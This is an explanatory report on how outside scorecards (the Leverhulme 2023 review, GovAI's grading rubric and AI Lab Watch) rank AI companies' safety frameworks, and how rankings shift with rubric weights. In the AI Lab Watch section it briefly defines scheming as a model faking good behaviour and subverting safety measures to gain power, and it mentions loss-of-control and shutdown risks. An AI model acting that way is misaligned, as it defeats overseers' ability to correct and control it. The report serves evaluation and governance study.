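# How Scorecards Rank AI Companies' Safety Frameworks, and How Much the Rankings Depend on the Rubric

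## What a safety framework scorecard measures

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its AI models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, or developers losing the ability to shut a model down. Examples of safety frameworks are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A scorecard is a published comparison that scores or grades several companies on the same questions. Outside groups have published scorecards of these frameworks since 2023.

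Every scorecard uses a rubric, which is the list of criteria, the scoring scale and the weights used to turn evidence into a score. Two scorers can read the same policies and rank the companies differently because their rubrics have different criteria, scales or weights. The companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind ("the leading labs") and xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta ("the four companies").

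### What a framework contains

The idea for these frameworks came in 2023 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. If a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes any further.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, covers five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; offensive cyberoperations; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first runs its most advanced models on benchmarks of general ability, such as scientific reasoning. Models that perform at the frontier on these benchmarks get a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out their most dangerous performance by fine-tuning them or giving them tools. Microsoft then rates each of these models low, medium,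 high or critical in each domain. The boundaries between these ratings are the capability thresholds. A model rates high on CBRN weapons, for instance, if it gives meaningful help to someone with a science education who wants to make and deliver a known weapon.

If a model is rated high, Microsoft must protect the model's weights (the files needed to copy it) against most cybercrime groups and insiders. It must also apply measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, and continue until a retest lowers the rating to medium or low. Executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release. Microsoft commits to pausing if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

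A full safety framework has risk domains, capability thresholds, safeguards, conditions for halting, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Not every company includes all of these. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) broke twelve frameworks into nine elements and recorded which companies included each one. All twelve had some deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine had capability thresholds, and only eight had conditions for halting development, which Amazon's and xAI's frameworks lacked.

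In this report's own tally of METR's table, Meta, Microsoft and the three leading labs have all nine elements, Amazon has eight and xAI has six. A scorecard based only on whether each element is present would tie the five companies with all nine for first place. Any difference between Meta's and Anthropic's rankings must come from how well the elements are written or what the companies do about them.

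### From the Seoul commitments to twelve frameworks

A few companies had published safety frameworks before any government asked for one. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three. The push for other companies to do the same came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the UK government announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories without a framework were to publish one before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

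The Seoul commitments, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, are more demanding than the frameworks that followed might suggest. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give examples. They also agreed to say what they would do when a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it "at all". They promised to adhere to these commitments and be publicly transparent about them. But the commitments are voluntary, and companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

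Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Ten came from original signatories and the other two from Magic and NVIDIA. Six of the original sixteen (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on METR's list.

### The four companies' current versions

xAI (2026) put the present version of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework into effect on 30 June 2026. Meta's current policy is Version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it announced on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) and which replaced its Frontier AI Framework. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework dates from February 2026 and revises a first version issued a year earlier. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* goes back to the Paris summit of February 2025, and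 whether Amazon has revised it since is unclear.

xAI has also changed its name. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), it became SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX. The June framework still carries the name xAI LLC and the scorecards grade the company as xAI, so the old name is the practical one to keep.

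The 2026 revisions broadened the risks that the frameworks cover. Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its risk domains, and Meta added loss of control. xAI's previous version (xAI, 2025), last updated in December, discussed two broad categories of risk, while the June version has four domains. But Meta seems to have weakened its commitment to halt development. METR quotes the original Meta framework as saying that if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". The matching sentence in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* omits those words, and Meta now says it will proceed with development only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". A scorecard finished before these revisions graded text that three of the four companies have since replaced.

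### Specificity, commitment strength and adherence

Specificity is how precisely a framework states its thresholds, safeguards and procedures. Microsoft's framework is more specific about some risks than others. For advanced autonomy, a model rates high if it can complete, on its own, a range of generalist tasks that would take a person several days. For loss of control and harmful manipulation, Microsoft sets no threshold and states only that it is researching how to evaluate models for these risks. A scorer will credit Microsoft with five domains if counting all risk domains, but three if counting only those with working thresholds.

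Commitment strength is how firmly a framework binds the company. Microsoft writes that "we will pause development and deployment" if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. In its section on critical incidents, xAI writes that "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". That sentence applies only once xAI has determined that leaving the system running would unjustifiably raise the risk, and even then the shutdown is optional.

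The comparison is a little unfair to xAI. Microsoft's sentence is about a model whose risks the company has failed to reduce, while xAI's is about an emergency in progress. Elsewhere in its framework, xAI says it "will only proceed" with a model if it determines the systemic risks to be acceptable. A scorer who reads only the emergency passage will mark xAI well below one who reads only the other. Loose wording is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the research group SaferAI, that most companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for actions as significant as pausing development.

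A commitment can be firm without being precise. Meta's "only if" is firm, but the condition is "acceptable levels", and the sentence gives no measure of what is acceptable, so an outsider could hardly ever show that Meta had broken the commitment. The sentence would score well on a rubric that measures only commitment strength, but not on one that measures specificity.

Adherence is whether a company does what its framework says. Checking this requires evaluation reports, release dates and incident records as well as the framework, and some promises are much easier to check than others. For example, Microsoft commits to rerunning its early-warning benchmarks on covered models at least every six months, and xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year. Both promises can be checked if the companies publish the results. Stelling and colleagues scored only the written commitments,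 and they list the possible gap between documents and practice as a limitation of their study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on a wider range of safety practices, says of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI that stated commitments are an "unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

### From criteria to a ranking

A criterion is one question on which a company is scored, and some scorecards call it an indicator. The scorer reads the evidence and gives a mark on some scale, perhaps a percentage, or a letter that converts to a number. Each criterion, or group of criteria, has a weight, the share of the total score that it supplies. If company $i$ has the mark $s_{ik}$ on criterion $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1, its total is the weighted average

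$$T_i = \sum_k w_k \, s_{ik}.$$

Some scorecards then average again across several scorers. The weights may be explicit, as they are for the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues use, or left to the scorers' judgment. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, grade whole domains and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts.

Grouping can also give criteria unequal weights that are easy to overlook. Suppose a rubric has four groups, each worth a quarter of the total. If criteria count equally within a group, each criterion in a group of 5 is worth 5% of the total, while each criterion in a group of 25 is worth 1%.

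An invented example shows how much a ranking can depend on the weights. A scorecard has only two criteria, specificity and commitment strength, and their weights add up to 100%. Company A scores 80 out of 100 on specificity and 40 on commitment strength, while Company B scores 50 and 60.

| Weight on specificity | Company A | Company B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 57.5 | B |
| 40% | 56 | 56 | Tie |
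| 50% | 60 | 55 | A |
| 75% | 70 | 52.5 | A |

The evidence about both companies is the same in every row. A rank reversal occurs when two companies swap places because the rubric changes while the evidence stays the same. The break-even weight is the weight at which their totals are equal. Here it is 40% on specificity, because B leads by 20 points on commitment strength, A leads by 30 on specificity, and 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4. The further a rubric's actual weight is from the break-even weight, the more the weight must change to reverse the ranking. If specificity has a weight of 50%, B overtakes A only if more than ten percentage points move from specificity to commitment strength.

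If A's mark on commitment strength rises from 40 to 65, A leads on both criteria. Its lead ranges from 5 points, with all the weight on commitment strength, to 30 points, with all the weight on specificity. A then dominates the other company, meaning it scores at least as high on every component, so no choice of weights can put it behind.

Whether one company dominates another depends, though, on how finely the scores are broken down. A company that scores 100 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria in a group averages 50 and beats a rival that scores 40 on both. If the second criterion had three quarters of the group's weight, the same company would average 25 and fall behind the rival. A scorecard that publishes only group scores can therefore make a company look dominant when its scores on the individual criteria would show that it isn't.

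The scale can have the same effect. If the scorer can give only 0, 50 or 100 and rounds each original mark to the nearest of these, A's 80 and 40 become 100 and 50, while B's 50 and 60 both become 50. A is now ahead on the first criterion and tied on commitment strength, where B had led by 20 points.

### Why the rankings matter in law

Until recently, a weak framework could hurt a company's reputation but had few other consequences. Two pieces of regulation have changed that. In the European Union, providers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose working groups Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework with "measurable" risk tiers, among other requirements, which makes specificity a legal requirement.

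California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and California can fine a company that violates its own. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of the duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It adds that, by outside estimates, only a few models had passed that computing threshold at the time, including models from OpenAI and xAI.

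Companies have rewritten their frameworks with these rules in mind. Microsoft names both in its change log, and xAI declared its December 2025 version compliant with SB 53. But the California law mostly holds a company to what it has written, and Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Developers therefore have a reason to write "we may", which leaves them very little to violate. Lawmakers seem unlikely to close this gap soon. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the more ambitious state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. For now, the judgment of whose framework is precise and binding is left largely to scorecards, and regulators, investors and business customers who rely on their rankings also accept each rubric's weights.

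## The Leverhulme Centre's 2023 scores and the GovAI rubric

Outside reviewers began scoring the companies before most of them had a safety framework. In September 2023 the UK's Technology Secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which opened on 1 November. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the three leading labs did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The start-up Inflection AI followed shortly afterwards. xAI, then only a few months old, was not on the list.

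In its reply, Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, the only document in the set that would count as a safety framework today. The other companies addressed nine headings the government had supplied, and some mainly described security work they had already done.

### Forty-two practices at two points each

On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to 42 practices under the same nine headings. It had already shown the guide to the companies. A few of the practices are demanding. For example, a company should state its risk thresholds as specific, testable observations, so that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Others are much less demanding, such as exploring databases of AI-generated content. The government called the guide a "potential menu" and did not rank the practices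 by importance or recommend a particular combination.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues turned the menu into a scorecard within four days, in a review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge. Fifteen researchers, with backgrounds in AI alignment, forecasting, regulation and security, compared each company's policy with each practice. A company earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it maybe met and 0 for each it failed, up to a maximum of 84. At least two people checked every mark. The reviewers converted each total to a percentage and then to a letter grade, from A for 90% or more to F for less than 50%.

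They set no weights for the nine areas, so areas with more practices supply a larger share of the total points. Security controls have eight practices, or 19% of the points. Responsible capability scaling, which covers risk thresholds, planned safeguards and pausing, has seven (17%), and preventing misuse has six (14%). Model evaluation, safety research and data controls have four practices each (10% per area). Model reporting, vulnerability reporting and labels for AI-generated content have three each (7% per area). These shares don't reflect a judgment about importance, and preparing to pause development earns the same two points as exploring a database of AI outputs. Responsible capability scaling is the only area that resembles a safety framework, and five sixths of the score lies outside it.

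The table gives every company's result. The points column is this report's own calculation from the published percentages, each of which fits only one whole number of points out of 84.

| Company | Score | Points | Letter | Area of main losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Data controls |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
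| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Responsible capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security controls, preventing misuse |

In the middle of the ranking, OpenAI is one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so changing one of its marks from "maybe meets" to "meets" would have produced a three-way tie. Anthropic's six-point lead is more solid, but it is smaller than the 14 points available for responsible capability scaling, where only Anthropic had a published policy.

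Some practices did not distinguish the companies from one another. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded it too broadly. None met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data.

### Why Amazon, Microsoft and Meta lost points

Amazon's reply was short. Its account of physical security at its data centres was strong, but under model reporting it mentioned neither risk management nor model cards (the documents that describe a model's uses and limits), and it did not commit to third-party audits. That area is worth only 6 points, so most of the 35 points Amazon lost must come from thin or missing answers elsewhere.

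The reviewers considered Microsoft's security controls excellent but wanted firmer protection for model weights, such as requiring more than one person to authorise access. Microsoft lost points mainly on responsible capability scaling, where it simply referred to OpenAI's Risk-Informed Development Policy. OpenAI had not finished that policy and lost points in the same area as a result.

Meta did well on safety research and badly on security controls and preventing misuse, which together account for a third of all points. The reviewers linked these low marks to Meta's decision to publish its models' weights for anyone to download. The government had written its misuse practices for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can filter requests and cut off abusive users, and it acknowledged that developers of open models cannot use many of these methods. Meta's 48% therefore partly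 reflects its choice of open release. That may be fair, since a company that cannot withdraw a dangerous model lacks a safeguard, whatever its reason for giving it up. Meta also lost at least 16 points in the other seven areas.

### How firm the order was

The published totals allow a partial test of the weights. If the nine areas had counted equally, at 11% each, a point in one of the smallest areas would have been worth more than two and a half times as much as a point in security. By this report's calculation, Meta's 40 points would then be worth at most 64%, if they lay in the smallest areas, and Anthropic's 69 would be worth at least 72%. Anthropic would therefore stay ahead of Meta however their points were spread. No other pair's order is certain from the totals alone, although the reviewers' comments rule out some extreme cases. For instance, Amazon could pass Anthropic only with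 full marks for model reporting, where it did poorly.

Microsoft's rank changed when the method changed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, published *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* on 31 October 2023. In it, MIRI's Nate Soares and Matthew Gray each ranked the same six policies by how good they judged them to be, without awarding points, and drew partly on what they knew of the companies. Soares put Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray's ranking was the same, except that he judged Anthropic and OpenAI about equal.

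Amazon and Meta come fifth and sixth on all three lists. Microsoft ties with Google DeepMind and is a point ahead of OpenAI on the Leverhulme list, but it is behind all three leading labs on the other two. Gray placed Microsoft below Google DeepMind because Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear risks or catastrophes, whereas Google DeepMind gave the example of a model helping someone assemble a bioweapon. On a checklist of 42 practices, an omission like that loses a company a few points at most, and good security can easily make up for it. The unstructured method was not very stable either. Soares first placed Microsoft above Google DeepMind and switched after hearing Gray's argument.

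Soares and Gray also noted that the Leverhulme reviewers had tested only whether the policies fitted the government's guidance, not whether they were good. Gray doubted that the policies contained much to compare. One company offered at most $15,000 for reports of security flaws, another offered at most $20,000, and a third gave no figure and might have offered more. Gray concluded that a meaningful evaluation would also need the companies' track records.

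The scores were soon out of date because OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within seven months, which removed their main reason for losing points. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had published theirs by the end of 2025. In March 2024, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues used the guidance again in *Responsible Scaling*, comparing Anthropic's policy with only the section on capability scaling. Their top recommendations for Anthropic and its competitors included verifiable risk thresholds, which amounts to asking for more specific policies. Zach Stein-Perlman, one of the Leverhulme co-authors, later created AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what companies do.

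### Seven criteria and no total

By the summer of 2024 all three leading labs had frameworks, and other companies had promised theirs. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed a way to grade them. All three researchers worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and Schuett had commented on the Leverhulme review. Their rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete.

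| Criterion | What the grader judges | Among the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it | Causal pathways, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Whether it would still work when something goes wrong or conditions change | Safety margins, redundancies, stress testing |
| Feasibility | Whether the company can realistically do what it promises | Difficulty of the commitments, competence, resources |
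| Compliance | Whether staff are likely to keep the commitments | Ownership, incentives, monitoring, oversight |
| Empowerment | Whether the people who implement the framework have what they need | Access, resources |
| Transparency | Whether outsiders can understand the framework and the reasons for it | Clarity, comprehensiveness, rationales |
| External scrutiny | Whether independent outsiders examine the framework and how the company applies it | Review by experts |

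The first two criteria concern effectiveness, the next three concern adherence, and the last two concern what Alaga and colleagues call assurance, meaning that outsiders have grounds to believe the framework meets the other criteria. For the causal pathways indicator under credibility, for example, a grader looks for a step-by-step explanation of how the framework's thresholds and safeguards would prevent the harm. A framework that lists a sensible security measure without connecting it to any threat would do badly on this indicator.

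Under the GovAI rubric, each criterion gets its own grade, from A for a gold standard to F for a substandard framework. The grader considers how well the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort is proportionate to the stakes. The Leverhulme grades instead combined many practices, so Meta's F in 2023 meant that it earned fewer than half the points across 42 of them.

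The rubric covers specificity mostly under transparency, through clarity and comprehensiveness. It has no separate criterion for commitment strength. A grader could mark down "we may consider pausing" for lack of clarity or credibility, but the same wording could raise a framework's feasibility score, because an optional promise is easy to keep. Three of the seven criteria cover adherence, but they mostly concern whether the company has the means, incentives and internal checks to follow its framework in the future. A company with an exemplary compliance structure and a history of broken promises would be hard to grade.

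### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. One is a survey, in which experts grade the frameworks separately. This is quick and can include many people, but an expert who spends an hour on a framework may miss an important passage.

In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and then grade again. The second round should remove disagreements caused by careless reading and leave those caused by differences of judgment. The Leverhulme reviewers had used a related method, combining independent marks with discussion.

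An audit can use more evidence than a survey of public documents, because a company can give independent auditors access to internal records and staff. That access is nearly essential for grading compliance and empowerment, since companies rarely publish how they reward staff for following a framework or what resources a safety team has. But an audit needs the company's consent. If Anthropic admitted auditors and xAI did not, their grades would be based on different evidence, and comparing them would mean little. A survey uses the same kind of evidence for every company, but its graders have to guess about criteria such as compliance and empowerment.

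The paper includes a sample table with a row of letter grades for each of five hypothetical frameworks. The table illustrates how results might look and supports no claim about Anthropic, Meta or any other company, though it is easy to misread as a ranking of them.

### Adding points and keeping grades apart

The Leverhulme total shows immediately which company is ahead, but it does so by letting strengths offset weaknesses. Microsoft's security points could make up for its lack of a capability scaling policy, and the 75% figure doesn't show this. Readers who think that no amount of data-centre security makes up for missing thresholds have to look at the marks for the separate practices. The reviewers published these in a spreadsheet, where readers could change any mark and see the effect on the total.

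Alaga and colleagues set no weights for the seven criteria and advise against combining the letter grades into one overall grade. This keeps a D for credibility visible beside an A for transparency, but it often leaves the frameworks unranked. One framework is clearly better than another only if its grades are at least as high on all seven criteria, in which case it dominates the other. If grades on the criteria were unrelated and never tied, one framework in a pair would dominate the other in only 1 of 64 comparisons, by this report's calculation. Dominance would be more common with real grades, since a company that takes one criterion seriously probably takes the others seriously too. Still, readers who want a ranking will usually have to choose weights, and different readers may choose different ones.

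Separate grades also involve some weighting within each letter. A grader who finds strong empirical evidence but no causal pathway must decide how much each counts towards credibility, and readers cannot see that decision from the final letter, much as they could not from a total.

Nobody appears to have published grades for a real framework under the rubric. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues still listed it as a proposal without an application, and objected that criteria such as robustness "leave open what practices would satisfy them". GovAI has since analysed a real framework in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and the case suggests how the seven grades could diverge. Under its old policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only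 if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind. A grader would probably lower the credibility grade for a promise that depends on competitors, but might raise the feasibility grade because Anthropic is more likely to keep such a promise.

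## AI Lab Watch's scoring of company actions

AI Lab Watch gives each company a single percentage, which Alaga and colleagues advised against. Zach Stein-Perlman launched the site in 2024 without funding or an organisation behind it, and redid the scorecard from scratch in May 2025, according to AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. The scorecard lists actions that AI companies can take to make extreme risks less likely, and credits each company for those that public information shows it taking. A company's safety framework is one of many sources of that information.

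This section uses an archived copy of the scorecard, which Stein-Perlman last updated on 13 July 2025. Anthropic scores highest with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Meta has 5%, xAI and Microsoft have 3% each, and DeepSeek has 1%. Stein-Perlman did not rate Amazon.

### Seven categories

Each total is a weighted average of seven category marks.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
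|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
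| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, including experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Scheming means that a model fakes good behaviour and subverts safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wants companies to prevent scheming if they can and otherwise be ready to catch it, especially when they use a model internally before releasing it.

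In the research category, a company should publish safety work on extreme risks and help outside researchers. Stein-Perlman's *AI labs can boost external safety research* suggests giving them early access to models, permission to fine-tune them, free usage credits and mentoring. Misuse prevention concerns models that a company runs on its own servers, once those models could enable a catastrophe. Information sharing covers incidents, risks and capabilities. Planning covers preparing for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety turns out to be hard.

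Stein-Perlman based each category's weight on how important it currently is for safety and how much useful information its criteria capture. Planning may therefore have a weight of only 6% because it matters less than the other categories or because outsiders can see so little of it. A reader who considers planning very important might still agree that the evidence is too thin to justify a weight of 20%.

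The marks are low nearly everywhere. Safety research is the only category in which any company gets more than half of the available credit.

### How safety frameworks enter the score

None of the seven categories is specifically for safety frameworks. A framework can serve as evidence in several of them, most obviously the categories for planning and for preparation for extreme security, which together have 18% of the weight. But having a framework adds little to a company's score. Microsoft published its first framework five months before the July update, and by METR's count it contained all nine common elements. Microsoft still scored only 1% for risk assessment, 1% for planning, and zero for both misuse prevention and extreme security.

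To do well in Stein-Perlman's security category, a company must be preparing to protect its model weights and code against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers, and must be ready by the time AI greatly speeds up research. This is security level 5 (SL5), the highest on the scale devised by the research institute RAND. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* concludes from the leading labs' published policies that the labs plan only for SL3 or SL4.

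Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's "High" security standard was too vague for anyone to tell whether a company was meeting it, and that its themes sounded like RAND's security level 2 (SL2) or slightly better. Google DeepMind named RAND levels up to SL4, but repeatedly described them as recommendations and offered no way to check them. Anthropic said its next standard, ASL-4, would stop theft by states, but had not yet specified it. The standard in force, ASL-3, did not cover state programmes that target the company specifically, or insiders who can request access to systems that handle the weights.

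OpenAI scores 0% for extreme security, Anthropic 3% and Google DeepMind 5%. Anthropic's text on ASL-3 is fairly specific about which attackers it does and doesn't cover, so it would do better under a rubric built around specificity. Under AI Lab Watch's rubric, a clear description of SL3 gets almost no credit. Stein-Perlman doesn't think SL5 is necessary yet, but estimates that building it takes at least a couple of years, so a company that hasn't started will probably not have it in time. The post also points out that all three companies reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor went ahead without comparable ones.

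Disclosure matters a lot in the misuse prevention scores. A month after the July update, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, which are filters that detect harmful requests or answers, but had released almost no information about them. The July scores fit that description, with Anthropic at 12%, OpenAI at 5% and Google DeepMind at 4%. A scorecard based on public information will unavoidably rate a company with good but undisclosed safeguards much like a company with none.

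Stein-Perlman also reads promises closely before giving credit for them. When a reader complained that the 2024 version ignored OpenAI's promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power, Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Since computing use was growing exponentially, this might be quite little by 2027.

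### The categories that separate the companies

Published weights are a poor guide to how much each category affects the ranking, because the effect also depends on how much companies' marks differ. Scheming risk prevention has the second-largest weight, 21%, but its marks range only from 2% to 8%, so by this report's calculation it can separate two companies by at most 1.3 points in the total. Safety research has two thirds of that weight but puts Anthropic 9.5 points ahead of xAI.

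Risk assessment and safety research together have 41% of the weight but supply 21 of Anthropic's 27 points. Meta gets 3.9 of its 4.6 points from research alone, and xAI gets 2.2 of its 2.9 from information sharing. The two companies have identical marks in five categories, and each scores 28% in the one that supplies most of its points, where the other scores zero. Meta's higher overall score (5% to 3%, rounded) therefore reflects its lead in research, not a slight lead in every category.

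### Recalculating the totals

The calculations below are this report's own and use the published category marks, which are whole percentages. Applying Stein-Perlman's weights to these marks reproduces every published total except DeepSeek's, which comes out at 1.5% instead of 1%, probably because the marks are rounded.

Many of the comparisons don't depend on the weights. Anthropic outscores OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek in every category. Google DeepMind outscores Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek in every category, although Stelling and colleagues, who scored written commitments, disagree about Meta. OpenAI scores at least as high as Meta and xAI in every category. Microsoft scores one point higher than OpenAI on planning, but it would rank above OpenAI overall only if planning had about 94% or more of the weight.

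These results hold for any weights between categories, but not for any weights on the criteria inside them.

Anthropic ranks first, but Google DeepMind scores higher on scheming, extreme security and planning, so the order depends on how the categories are weighted. Google DeepMind would draw level if the combined weight of those three categories rose from 39% to about 73%. It would also draw level if the weight of planning alone rose from 6% to about 39%, with the other categories kept in proportion, but few readers would give planning that much weight.

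The weight on information sharing affects the ranking more than any other weight. The table shows the totals as that weight changes and the other six stay in proportion to one another. One column gives all seven categories equal weight.

| Company | Information sharing 0% | 8% (published) | 25% | 60% | All categories equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.8 | 27.5 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 25.6 |
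| Google DeepMind | 21.7 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 20.1 |
| OpenAI | 16.1 | 17.4 | 20.1 | 25.7 | 15.4 |
| Meta | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| xAI | 0.8 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 17.1 | 4.4 |
| Microsoft | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

xAI moves most. With no weight on information sharing it comes last, behind DeepSeek. It passes Microsoft at just under 8%, so the two are effectively tied under the published weights, and the 0.08 points between them are smaller than the rounding error in the marks. It passes Meta at about 13%. The general rule for that pair is simple: because Meta's 28% and xAI's 28% are the same size, whichever of research and information sharing has more weight decides the order, and equal weights produce an exact tie.

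OpenAI passes Google DeepMind when the category's weight reaches about 23%. That is roughly three times the published weight, but someone who thinks outside scrutiny is what keeps companies honest might well choose it. xAI would pass Google DeepMind only if this one category counted for more than about 58% of the score.

Dropping the safety research category keeps the top three companies in the same order but moves Meta from fourth place to sixth. There is a case for dropping it if the question is how a company handles the risks of its own models, since publishing research mostly helps everyone else. Without it, Anthropic has 21%, Google DeepMind 15%, OpenAI 14% and xAI 3.4%. Meta is just behind Microsoft, and both are below 1%.

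Different marks could also change the order, and small changes are enough in the lower half. Microsoft would overtake Meta if its mark for risk assessment rose from 1% to 8%. It would need 55%, more than Anthropic has, to reach OpenAI. So fairly large errors of judgment would not close the gap between the leading labs and the rated companies below them.

### Objections to the numbers

Stein-Perlman makes modest claims for the scores, writing on the site "I endorse the words more than the numbers" and calling the weights and the scores on particular criteria "largely judgment calls". In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the 2025 version, Stein-Perlman (2025) reported not feeling "great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information.

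Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, the website had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they were much better than nothing, that more conservative alternatives would lose real information, and that there was no obvious way to make the numbers less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had done some of the design, defended them as a guide to the content because big differences within a row, or unusually high or low marks, show readers where to start in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

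Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown by company but thought it silly to give a score "based on guesswork", and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Three months later nobody had answered. Presumably 100% means a company does everything on the list. A score of 37% is harder to interpret, because it depends on which actions Stein-Perlman listed and how many points each one earns. The percentages are more useful for comparing companies than for judging any one of them. A reader of the 2024 version had worried about this too, and hoped nobody would take a high score as proof that a company was safe.

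The 2024 version also drew criticism over open weights. Stein-Perlman's deployment criteria favoured companies that kept their most powerful models private or offered them only through their own servers. A reader objected that this penalised open release, which wasn't clearly harmful at the time, and that Meta did hold back some image and video models because of deepfakes. A second reader initially disagreed with the objection but later agreed. The criteria did allow a company to release weights if it had a risk assessment that could lead it to stop releasing them. But, as in the Leverhulme review, Meta could not earn points for countermeasures that are impossible with open release, such as checking customers' identities, however careful its policy was.

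Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed and said a better criterion would credit a company that either checks identities or shows that it is prepared to start doing so once its models reach some capability threshold. Stein-Perlman doubted that the correction would change any company's score and added that capturing every nuance would make the scorecard harder to read. The 2025 category is narrower, covering only models offered through a company's servers. Meta scores 0% in it, as do xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, so removing the category would leave the order unchanged.

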